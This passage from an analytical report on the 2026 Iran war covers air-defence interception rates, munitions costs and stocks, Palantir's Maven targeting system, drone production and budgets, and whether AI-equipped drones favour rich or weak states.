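| Qatar | About 68 percent missiles | Two of three cruise missiles in an attack reported on April 1 |

The UAE's percentages come from a military briefing reported in The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks*. Air defenses brought down 755 of 812 drones, and the other 57 landed inside the country. They also destroyed 172 of 186 ballistic missiles. Of the rest, 13 fell into the sea and one landed in the UAE.

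Governments under attack have a reason to report high interception rates, and their figures may include drones and missiles that American forces shot down. Still, CSIS notes that Ukraine has achieved similar rates when it had enough air defenses, which makes these numbers believable.

### What the attacks damaged

Iran hit some of the most expensive and scarce equipment in the region. FPRI lists a large early warning radar in Qatar, several radars that guide THAAD missile defenses, and a tactical radar in Bahrain. The Hoover Institution prices the Qatar radar at $1.1 billion and says an attack in Saudi Arabia damaged five American refueling aircraft. Drones and missiles often arrived together, so we can't credit all of the damage to cheap weapons.

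The Inspector General's report puts American equipment losses at $3.7 billion by June 29, including losses that Iran did not cause directly. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) says the war destroyed four F-15 fighters, three of which Kuwaiti forces shot down by mistake. CSIS attributes these mistakes partly to a sky crowded with drones.

American commanders also spread their forces across the region, often to new bases, to make them harder to hit. But according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, the attacks caused extensive damage to bases without reducing American operations.

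The economic damage was much larger than one would expect from the number of hits. Drones and missiles cut Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports by 17 percent, and drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Nearly 70 percent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or specific oil facilities.

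### How American bombing became cheaper

The American attack was far larger than Iran's. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck more than 750. By March 10, US forces had struck more than 5,000.

Sources disagree on later totals. CSIS counts more than 13,000 targets for US forces alone over the 39 days before the ceasefire. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) gives 13,000 for American and Israeli forces together in the first month. The CSIS figure fits better with the Pentagon's statements, which had already credited the two countries with over 15,000 targets by the fourteenth day.

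At first the United States relied heavily on long-range missiles that let ships and aircraft stay away from Iranian air defenses. It fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 Air Force JASSM missiles before the ceasefire. A JASSM costs $2.6 million and carries a 1,000-pound warhead.

Once American and Israeli aircraft had suppressed Iran's air defenses, bombers could fly close enough to drop ordinary bombs fitted with a satellite guidance kit called JDAM. A 1,000-pound bomb and its kit together cost less than $100,000. CSIS dates most of the switch to these bombs to between the seventh and tenth days of the war. The switch let US forces hit 300 to 500 targets a day for weeks at a far lower cost than before.

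A large state can therefore have cheap precision too. In this war, expensive aircraft gave their owner cheaper firepower than drones could. The LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000 and carries a 40-pound warhead, or $875 per pound of warhead. The guided bomb costs less than $100 per pound. These figures leave out the bomber, its crew and the campaign that cleared the way. Iran could not do the same because it would have needed all three.

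The damage to Iran was severe, though estimates vary. At the end of March, Central Command said that strikes had damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's drone production facilities and half the stockpiles, launch equipment and trained crews behind its large drone attacks. News reports at the time said US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's drone capability. After a final week of heavier bombing, military estimates reached 85 percent.

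General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said the coalition had attacked about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories (DefenseScoop, 2026). An attacked factory may still work, or workers may move its machines elsewhere. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and one-way attack drones, according to Fox News.

### What Maven contributed

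The best-known AI in this war was the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of the Pentagon program to analyze drone video. It gathers satellite images, video and other intelligence, identifies possible targets, and helps staff match them with weapons. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

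That number is weaker evidence for AI because, according to CSIS, planners were working from Central Command's long-standing target list, so analysts had chosen many of the targets well before the war. Software could still have helped update the list, assign aircraft and missiles, and keep so many attacks from interfering with one another. Hitting 1,000 prepared targets also required enough aircraft, ships and missiles to strike them all at once.

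Maven could have made more difference after the first week, when planners needed new targets. Staff had to find each one, confirm what it was, and plan the attack. CSIS thinks the supply of new targets probably slowed as the original list ran out, though crews also needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance. If AI had removed this bottleneck, planners should have had little trouble refilling the list. But 300 to 500 targets a day is still a lot, and a staff without Maven might have managed far fewer, though these figures don't show how many.

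One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. According to The Next Web, he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

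These explanations are compatible. If the target list contained old information about the site, the error began before any software processed it. But a staff that handles 1,000 targets a day has less time to check whether a building has changed use, and may trust a system that presents the old information as current. In that case, AI would have made an existing mistake harder to catch. Only the Pentagon's investigation could show whether this happened at Minab.

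Maven is also a poor example of low-cost AI. The model may be cheap to run, but it relies on expensive satellites and aircraft for data and on expensive forces to act on its results. Maven fits Horowitz's military-only scenario, in which AI mostly helps leading powers.

### Interceptors fired and interceptors left

The war used up American interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Researchers at the Payne Institute, part of the Colorado School of Mines, tracked munitions use through public reports and expert checks. By their count, American and Gulf forces fired 943 Patriot interceptors in the first 96 hours, about as many as factories produce in 18 months. Gulf states fired nearly twice as many as the United States.

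Over the first 16 days, the same ledger records 11,294 munitions of all kinds, worth about $26 billion, for the United States, Israel and their partners. The Inspector General's lower figure for munitions, $22.3 billion by June 29, covers only American spending.

Stock estimates are less certain because the real numbers are classified. CSIS starts with the deliveries in public budget documents, then subtracts missiles fired in tests and earlier wars or sent to Ukraine. It estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot missiles left in late July, about a third of its prewar stock.

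CSIS also estimated that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors remained from a prewar stock of 452, which would mean the United States had used between 38 and 48 percent of them. THAAD stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot can, and each interceptor costs $12.7 million. But CNN put the share used at nearly 80 percent for THAAD and about half for Patriot, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026).

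Ballistic missiles, rather than cheap drones, probably caused most of the interceptor shortage. CSIS says that US forces almost never fired Patriots at drones, though Gulf states may have done so early in the war. Firing two or three interceptors at each ballistic missile would account for most of the 943 used in the first 96 hours. Defenders did waste some interceptors on drones. The RUSI article reports a case in which they fired eight Patriots at one drone.

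Defenders mostly used helicopters, fighter jets and short-range weapons against drones. They fired about 509,500 rounds from guns in the first 16 days at a cost of $25 million, compared with at least $19 billion for missile interceptors. Fighter jets also used air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each, much less than a Patriot but about 20 to 30 times the price of a Shahed.

CSIS estimated that the US military still had about half of its THAAD interceptors in late July, although the RUSI article had warned in March that it was a month or less from running out. The interceptors lasted mainly because Iran's launches had fallen so much. The United States made its remaining interceptors last longer by attacking launchers, which a defender without a strong air force could not have done.

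Trump said in September that the United States had more munitions than it could use. The Inspector General found "strategic inventory shortfalls", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). The two claims may be compatible, since *Last Rounds?* judged in April that the country had enough missiles for any plausible continuation of this war but would be short in a war with China.

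### Why money does not refill the stocks quickly

The American government responded to the shortage with large orders. In July the Army expanded a one-year Patriot contract with Lockheed Martin into a seven-year deal worth $58 billion. According to CSIS, Lockheed plans to raise output from about 600 missiles a year to 2,000 by 2030.

About half of current production goes to other countries. At that rate, the United States would get 300 missiles a year and need about five years to replace the roughly 1,500 it had used by July. Higher output should shorten this, but new orders have often taken more than four years from budget request to final delivery. The short-term outlook is worse for THAAD, because the United States has received no new interceptors since August 2023 and expects the next ones by April 2027.

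Some limits on production lie far down the supply chain. Boeing makes the part that guides a Patriot to its target, and FPRI identifies the supply of that part as the main limit on how many Patriots Lockheed can finish. One plant in Utah supplies all the American-made oxidizer for solid rocket motors, and one in Tennessee makes the main high explosives. FPRI estimates that replacing everything the coalition fired in the first 96 hours would take 18 kilograms of gallium, a metal whose production China dominates. The damaged radar in Qatar contains about 75 kilograms of gallium.

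These delays give Iran some influence over American plans elsewhere. The Pentagon moved air defenses from Asia to the Middle East, and Japan has reportedly heard that its 400 Tomahawks may arrive late. Gulf states are waiting behind the United States for new Patriots, even though they initially fired more of them than it did.

The shortage began before the Iran war. The Army's chief of staff had already warned that it would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026). CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that the Pentagon often cut munitions to pay for ships and aircraft, which stay visible for decades and help deter enemies. The war exposed the effects of this purchasing choice, which the United States can change, but only slowly.

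### How little AI the Shaheds carried

Most evidence about what was inside Iran's drones comes from wreckage. On March 3 the UAE displayed the remains of three models, the Shahed-136, the smaller Shahed-107 and the jet-powered Shahed-238. CSIS's account of the campaign mentions no AI aboard any of them. The most advanced electronics it describes were in a Geran-2 drone that may have come from Russia. That drone had a Kometa antenna, which resists jamming but does not recognize or choose targets.

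Wreckage can't rule out AI in other drones, but Iran did not need AI to hit most of its targets, because airports, fuel tanks and radars stay in one place. Iran's more accurate attacks later in the campaign could have come from choosing coordinates more carefully.

Moving ships are harder to hit with preset coordinates, but an operator with a camera and a radio link can hit them without AI, as Ukrainian boat crews do in the Black Sea. Iran also used mines, missiles and armed boats against shipping, and many of its targets were at anchor or moving slowly through narrow lanes.

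AI may matter more to defenders than to attackers. CSIS recommends that the United States combine cheap interceptor drones with software that merges data from radars, cameras and microphones, and with onboard AI that recognizes an incoming drone despite jamming. If that works, better AI could reduce the advantage Iran got from cheap drones that used almost no AI.

### Two blockades

Iran came out of the fighting much weaker. It lost its supreme leader, many other senior officials, and much of its navy and arms industry. The American blockade has since severely restricted its oil exports. According to Global Rift, Iran's currency has fallen to record lows, and in November the government began limiting how much subsidized bread each person could buy.

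Yet the government survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba replaced him within nine days. Boot points out that the campaign did not secure Iran's nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. The campaign also left the United States with a closed strait, a problem it did not have on February 27.

Iran has used the Strait of Hormuz to bargain. In August, Washington appeared ready to let Iran and Oman manage it, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). By September, American and Iranian negotiators were discussing a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, says neither side wanted to give up its leverage first.

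Iran's hold on the strait has weakened since the spring. Tanker traffic dropped almost to zero in March, and Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026) still described the strait as closed in late August. That month US forces finished clearing more than 100 suspected mines from the main lanes. Central Command said that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed under American protection by the end of November.

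Oil flows through Hormuz have recovered more than overall shipping. In mid-October, preliminary estimates put oil flows at about 82 percent of the prewar level, including cargo transferred between ships in the Gulf of Oman. In mid-November, overall shipping was still about two-thirds below normal. Iran had attacked or seized more than 90 merchant ships by mid-October, and insurance remained very expensive.

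In the spring this was denial, because the United States could not get merchant ships through the strait in normal numbers even though it controlled the air above much of Iran. By autumn it looked more like cost imposition, because most of the oil was moving again but only with a large and continuing naval effort.

### Drones, missiles or geography

Supporters of precise mass can point to how long Iran kept up its attacks. Israel's military reported that it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the sixteenth day. Iran could still send some drones every day because they were easier to hide and could take off from simple sites. Drones made up about 71 percent of the attacks on Gulf states in the first week of March.

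A few hits are enough to disrupt shipping. Suppose Iran fires ten $35,000 drones for every 100 ships that cross, and defenders stop nine. If the tenth does $20 million in damage, Iran has spent $350,000, and insurers have to collect at least $200,000 from each ship to cover the loss. Hammes predicted this effect on insurance rates.

The comparison with Ukraine is the best evidence that geography mattered. Over nearly the same weeks, Russia launched more than 10,000 drones of the same family, and Ukraine stopped a similar share. Iran launched fewer than half as many but had a much greater effect on the world economy. The Washington Institute attributes this to the short distance between Iranian launch sites and important targets in the Gulf, only 100 to 300 kilometers, and to the oil and gas that pass through the strait.

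Ballistic missiles also caused many of the effects that people credit to drones. They forced defenders to use up Patriot and THAAD interceptors, and they made up most of the attacks on Qatar, where gas exports fell. These missiles are not cheap in Horowitz's sense, and Iran spent decades developing them.

Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of ships in and around the Gulf in the 1980s, yet oil kept flowing through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait was just as narrow then, so geography can't fully explain what happened in 2026. Iran had better weapons in 2026, but it also had a stronger reason to use them. It was fighting for the survival of its government, whereas in the 1980s it needed the strait open for its own exports.

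The most plausible explanation is that geography made a small number of hits valuable, missiles depleted the best air defenses, and drones let Iran keep threatening targets after it had lost most of its missile launchers. AI is not needed to explain any of these effects.

Few weak states could copy the result, because most, including Estonia, do not sit beside narrow waters that carry much of the world's trade, as Iran and the Houthis do. The Hoover Institution calls drones "a tool of denial, not of control", and this has been true even for Iran. Drones helped it keep other countries' tankers out of the strait, but they have not gotten Iranian tankers past the US Navy, which destroyed five in September.

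## Spending and production records: the financial barrier

Iran kept launching drones through five weeks of bombing because it had tunnels, stockpiles and many small launch sites. The $35,000 price of a Shahed does not include these or the other support that Gilli and Gilli emphasize. Budgets and production records show roughly how much these additional needs cost and which states are paying for them.

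### What a small drone costs with its support

The most useful published figures are American. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the US Army announced a $1 billion program in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. That is about $2,900 per drone.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 also includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative. Of this, $16.9 billion would buy drones and other uncrewed machines, and $14.4 billion would go to defenses against enemy drones. The rest is for logistics under attack ($13.5 billion), software that lets machines work together ($4.5 billion), and institutional systems and personnel ($4.3 billion). Excluding those defenses, the Pentagon requests $1.32 for support for every dollar it requests for machines.

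The estimate below applies those proportions to the Army's 340,000 drones and adds crews and terminal guidance.

| Item | Basis | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 drones | Army program | $1.00 billion |
| Logistics | 80 cents per dollar of drones, as in the 2027 request | $0.80 billion |
| Software for working together | 27 cents per dollar, as in the request | $0.27 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 25 cents per dollar, as in the request | $0.25 billion |
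| Crew pay | Assumes crews of three, 500 drones per crew a year, and $100,000 per person a year | $0.20 billion |
| Terminal guidance | Assumes $150 per drone | $0.05 billion |
| Total | | $2.57 billion, or about $7,600 per drone |

The full cost is about 2.6 times the price of the drones. If 30 percent of the drones hit something, each hit costs about $25,000, or about $10,000 counting only the drones. The $25,000 is still far less than an armored vehicle costs, but it may be more than the cost of the motorcycles and old trucks that FPV drones are often used against.

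The two AI items, guidance and cooperative software, make up about an eighth of the total. Guidance could cost more. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a Carnegie AI Safety newsletter article, prices the TFL-1 module at $150 to $620. At $620, guidance for the whole force would cost about $210 million, still much less than logistics.

The result depends most on how often crews fly. If each crew used only 50 drones a year, the force would need about 10,000 people instead of 1,000, and the cost per drone would rise to about $13,000. A peacetime army has this problem because it must pay and train crews that use few drones.

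Drones also go out of date. The Pentagon chooses its suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. In the first, early in 2026, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometers. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that a few months later, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. An army that stocked up in the spring would have had many outdated drones by autumn. Replacing a third of the force early, with new guidance modules, would add about $350 million to the estimate.

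These proportions are only a rough guide, because the budget request covers large machines as well as small ones, and some of the logistics money would support other forces. The estimate also leaves out satellites, surveillance aircraft and the headquarters that choose targets. Ukraine must be spending much less per drone, because support at the American level would cost about $4,700 for each one, or $47 billion a year for the ten million it now says it makes. Lower pay and a front that trucks can reach help keep its costs down. A state that had to send its drones across an ocean would spend closer to the American figure.

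Even a modest force is a serious expense for a very small state. The US Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 includes $175 million for the Baltic Security Initiative, which helps Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. At $7,600 per drone, including support, that would pay for about 23,000 drones, fewer than Ukraine says it makes in a day.

### How many drones each state makes

Public figures for drone production mix stocks, annual output and targets, and several have changed since the middle of 2026.

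| State | Figure often quoted | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Seven million drones planned for 2026 | Ten million a year, with a target of 20 million |
| Russia | Target of up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day | $12 billion planned for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 |
| United States | Stock of 16,000; target of 300,000 by 2027 | About 30,000 small attack drones ordered and 60,000 more planned; target of more than 200,000 by 2027 |

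Ukraine has passed the goal of seven million drones that Boot quoted in June. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave the figure of ten million in July. In November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gave an estimate of eight to nine million FPV drones for the year, which is consistent with his total.

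Some reports exaggerate the growth. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times the 2025 level, a rise of about 270 percent. This figure measures deliveries to one agency rather than national production, and the agency may be buying a larger share of that production.

The number of drones a country makes is also a poor measure of how much it spends on them. Ten million FPV drones at $500 each cost $5 billion. If Russia met its target of 1,000 Geran-2s a day, it would make only 365,000 a year, but at $35,000 each they would cost almost $13 billion.

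Russia does not seem to be launching anywhere near 1,000 drones a day. On November 16, Ukrainian Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi said Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones that month (217 a day), up from about 530 in August (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones*). Russia launched 158 long-range drones that day, 77 of them jet-powered. In the last week of the month, it averaged 131 one-way attack drones of all kinds a day, by Jomini of the West's count. Either Russia is saving many Gerans for later or it makes fewer than its target.

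Switching to jet-powered drones may mean Russia can build fewer of them. Zelenskyy said in September that Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent of jet-powered drones and more than 90 percent of ordinary Shaheds, according to *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). If every drone that Ukraine fails to intercept reaches its target, Russia spends $350,000 on ordinary Shaheds for each one that arrives at a 90 percent interception rate. A jet that gets through 45 percent of the time is a better buy if it costs less than about $157,000. Russia can therefore pay up to four and a half times as much per drone and still gain, but its drones are then no longer very cheap. Zelenskyy is also the source of the $12 billion figure, which he attributed to Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence. He has a reason to publicize a growing threat,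 since he is asking allies for air defenses.

American production is far behind both. Boot's 16,000 was a stock the US military had built up over years, while Ukraine makes and uses up millions of drones annually. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted its first batch under the new program and sent nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. US Central Command, which fought Iran, received just over 1,300 one-way attack drones during the year (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). At its target rate, Russia would produce that many in a day and a half. Central Command also received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, so to date the United States has concentrated more on stopping cheap drones than on using them.

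China doesn't publish how many military drones it makes, so estimates of how many it could make in a war rest on its industrial capacity. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and about 27,000 in Germany. Most of those robots make cars, electronics and other civilian goods. But China already makes most of the world's civilian drones, and with that much automated industry it could probably make more military drones than Ukraine if it chose to. If cheap weapons make factories more important, the main beneficiary could be China, one of the two largest military powers.

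### Who pays for Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's factories have grown faster than its budget. According to Radio Svoboda, Zelenskyy warned in September that a defense funding gap threatened the winter's drone supply, with about a third of the missing money meant for drones to be used from January to March. On October 7, the European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles, and Powers reports that another €15.4 billion of the year's EU defense support remained unused. According to *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukraine announced plans in November to double drone supplies and triple its long-range strikes with European support, although Washington had asked it to concentrate on the front.

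A country of Ukraine's size can therefore make drones in very large numbers, but it still needs richer states to pay for them. Those states gain some influence over how it fights, though Ukraine's refusal to give up long-range strikes shows that this influence is limited. Russia can pay for its own drones. The EU defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Russia could use about 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Наступного року РФ може використати проти України близько 20 мільйонів дронів*. If he is right, Ukraine would have to reach its own target of 20 million to keep up.

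### Half a percent of the American budget

Horowitz and Kahn estimated in March that the United States spends less than 0.5 percent of its defense budget on fielding precise mass. Half a percent of that year's budget was about $5 billion. That would buy ten million FPV drones at Ukrainian prices, as many as Ukraine makes, or 1.7 million at the Army's price of $2,900 each.

A month later, the Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That included $54.6 billion for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which had received only $225.9 million the year before. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the full defense budget request at $1.45 trillion, so drones and counter-drone systems would take about 5 percent.

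Congress has not agreed to pay for most of this. The request relies on a separate $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass without Democratic votes. President Trump called for it again on November 12, but many thought the full request was unlikely to pass (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). Six days later, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said it was still an "open question" whether his party had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen" at that size (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

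The Senate's draft of the regular defense bill provides much less money for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems out of nearly $1.1 trillion, a little under 0.6 percent. This share isn't directly comparable with Horowitz and Kahn's figure because it includes research and counter-drone defenses. Adding the bill's $1.9 billion for new, cheaper missiles would bring it to about 0.75 percent. By comparison, the bill provides $11.1 billion to buy, modify and sustain F-35 fighters and $40.6 billion for long-term contracts for established missiles, including Patriots and Tomahawks.

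The senators avoided a single large payment because they think progress on drones and munitions needs steady funding every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the roughly $50 billion he wants for autonomous systems as a one-time investment. The senators' argument seems right for weapons that armies use up and that go out of date in months. A company that gets no second order after a big one will close its production line, and the drones it delivered will soon need replacing.

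If the extra package fails, the Pentagon could still find the money. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning the most advanced and expensive ones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). The United States faces almost no financial barrier to a large drone force, but it has to decide what to give up, and Congress and the military services have so far preferred to keep buying what they already have.

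American prices could still be a handicap. The Air Force's new "affordable" cruise missiles cost up to $250,000 each, according to Boot, about seven times as much as a Shahed, though the two are not equally capable. The US could absorb this difference against most opponents because its defense budget is so much larger than theirs, but the difference would matter against China, which has both money and cheap factories.

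### Chinese motors and American chips

Most cheap drones depend on parts from China. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google Cloud and Airbus, argues that China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to a summary by Vision of Humanity. He also says China has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. Ten million small quadcopters need 40 million motors, four for each drone. China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and both Russia and Ukraine have built FPV drones largely from Chinese components.

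The jump in the price of fiber-optic cable showed how much a shortage of one part can matter. China could cause a similar jump in the price of motors or batteries by restricting sales to one side. A poor state would suffer most, because it uses drones mainly for their low price. A rich state can build up stocks, pay more or subsidize its own factories for the magnets used in motors.

The United States is already trying to replace Chinese parts. The Pentagon says the drones from its second Gauntlet were cheaper and better than those from the first and relied more on American suppliers, according to Harper. So replacing Chinese parts need not make drones more expensive, at least for a buyer who can promise to order tens of thousands. But the Pentagon's statement doesn't show how far down the supply chain the change goes, and a motor assembled in Ohio may still contain Chinese magnets.

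China's control also has limits, because the same motors and batteries go into toys, tools and bicycles, and traders can resell them through other countries. American sanctions have similarly failed to keep Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small American-designed computer, out of Russia's V2U drone. But smuggling thousands of chips is much easier than smuggling 40 million motors, so China's control over mass production is probably stronger than America's control over the computers inside a few advanced drones.

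Expensive weapons such as the Patriot depend on Chinese supply, as cheap FPV drones do. By Urbanski's figures, more than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems rely on minerals that China controls.

### Training a model and running it

As Horowitz pointed out in 2018, training an AI model takes far more computing power than running the finished one. Training means using large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters.

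A common rule of thumb compares the computing needed to train and run large language models, which process text as short fragments called tokens. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* calculations, while producing one token takes about 2*N*. Training therefore takes about as much computing as producing 3*D* tokens. A small model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to produce about 45 trillion before running it had taken as much computing as training it. If each drone flight used 10,000 tokens, a force that made ten million flights a year would take about 450 years to use that many.

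A state that had to train such a model from scratch would face a financial barrier, but one that downloads a finished model avoids nearly all of it. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run and modify these models. The best are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed models. Vision of Humanity reports that running leading Chinese models costs as little as one-fiftieth as much as running American ones, and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. China can't withdraw a model once another army has downloaded it, although it can stop exporting motors.

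Running costs are also falling quickly. If the cost of a given task fell tenfold a year, for example, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in a year and $10 in two.

Lower prices matter most for field tasks such as translating intercepted calls or sorting reports. A poor state can now afford AI analysis that would have been too expensive two years ago. A rich state can analyze far more material for the same money, but only if it has more to analyze.

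A months-long lag matters more for some jobs than others. Russia and Ukraine adapt to each other so quickly that even a short lead could help an army whose model is clearly better at writing software or finding weaknesses in enemy networks. A stronger language model would add little to steering a drone into a truck, because the software needs to recognize and track the truck, and a cheap module can already do that.

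### What fits on a drone

Falling prices in data centers don't remove the physical limits of a computer carried on an aircraft. One version of the Jetson Orin computer has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read about 100 gigabytes a second from it. A language model with eight billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up four gigabytes. The computer has to read all four gigabytes for every token, so it can produce at most about 25 tokens a second. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed the same way, would need 500 gigabytes and would not fit.

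A small language model generating 25 tokens a second takes about five seconds to write a 100-word plan, while a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters. The model could choose among routes or divide targets among several drones, but faster and simpler software would have to steer them.

Price is a bigger problem than weight or power. The computer uses far less electricity than the motors, but it costs several hundred dollars, about as much as a whole FPV drone. It makes more sense on a $35,000 one-way attack drone, where it adds only one or two percent to the cost.

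Some of these limits will loosen. Part of the fall in AI prices comes from smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones, which helps because a drone's memory is fixed. But the largest models will probably remain on the ground, where a drone can use them only while its radio link works. A state that relied on them would make its drones vulnerable to jamming again, the problem onboard AI was meant to solve.

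### Would language-model drones favor rich states?

Carnegie AI Safety argues that language models could reverse the gains that cheap drones have given to weaker states. In its scenario, a language model aboard the drone would plan the mission and command separate programs for vision and flight. One person could direct a swarm in ordinary language. Smaller states could afford such models too, but a model needs information about what is happening around it to plan well. The United States and China have the satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply that information. Maven alone had 179 live data feeds in 2024. A drone already circling over enemy territory could receive a target's location and attack within minutes instead of hours, before the target could move or fire.

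The advantage in this argument comes from sensors, not from the cost of AI. The argument is therefore a version of Gilli and Gilli's point about support, and it is plausible for the same reason. If software removed the shortage of pilots, the state with the best information would have the most useful work for its drones.

The argument is weaker at the front line. Ukraine's surveillance drones watch the ground where its attack drones fly, and a cheap camera a kilometer from a trench may be more useful than an expensive satellite. Ukraine also has years of combat footage for training models, which most richer armies lack. A state also does not need 179 feeds to hit a refinery, a radar or a parked aircraft. The newsletter counts Iran's Shaheds among the drones that helped weaker states catch up, but the Shaheds needed almost no AI, and better AI in American drones would not stop Iran from launching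 them.

The information also has to reach the drone. Carnegie AI Safety suggests directional optical links, which are hard to jam, but these need a clear line of sight and someone to keep relays working over enemy territory. That would favor a state that already controls the air. Such a state might gain less time than the newsletter expects, because Vision of Humanity reports that Central Command had already cut a targeting process from hours or days to seconds in the Iran war. If both accounts are partly right, the remaining delay is probably in getting a weapon to the target. Drones waiting overhead would shorten that delay with or without a language model.

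Language-model drones would help a rich state most in hunting moving targets far behind enemy lines, such as missile launchers. This help would be valuable because Iran's surviving launchers were one reason the war used up so many interceptors. But the United States already had far better information than Iran in 2026, and it still couldn't reopen the Strait of Hormuz by finding and destroying launch sites.

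## Organizational evidence: which militaries change how they fight

The United States can afford millions of cheap drones, yet the command that fought Iran received just over 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026. Congress has been slow to pay for more, but that is only part of the reason. A military also has to decide who may buy drones, who flies them and which existing jobs the drones take over.

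### Which states acquire drones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset of the spread of drones and used it to test whether countries' interests or their capacity better explains which ones acquire drones.

Threats helped create the demand for drones, but technological capacity limited what a state could get. States with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, apparently for different reasons.

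In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which states pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, because China had started exporting armed drones. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue them, which suggests that some buyers wanted prestige as well as military power.

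According to IISS's *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), several Gulf states tried to buy large American drones, but the United States restricted sales under an international agreement on missile technology. They bought drones from a new seller, China, instead.

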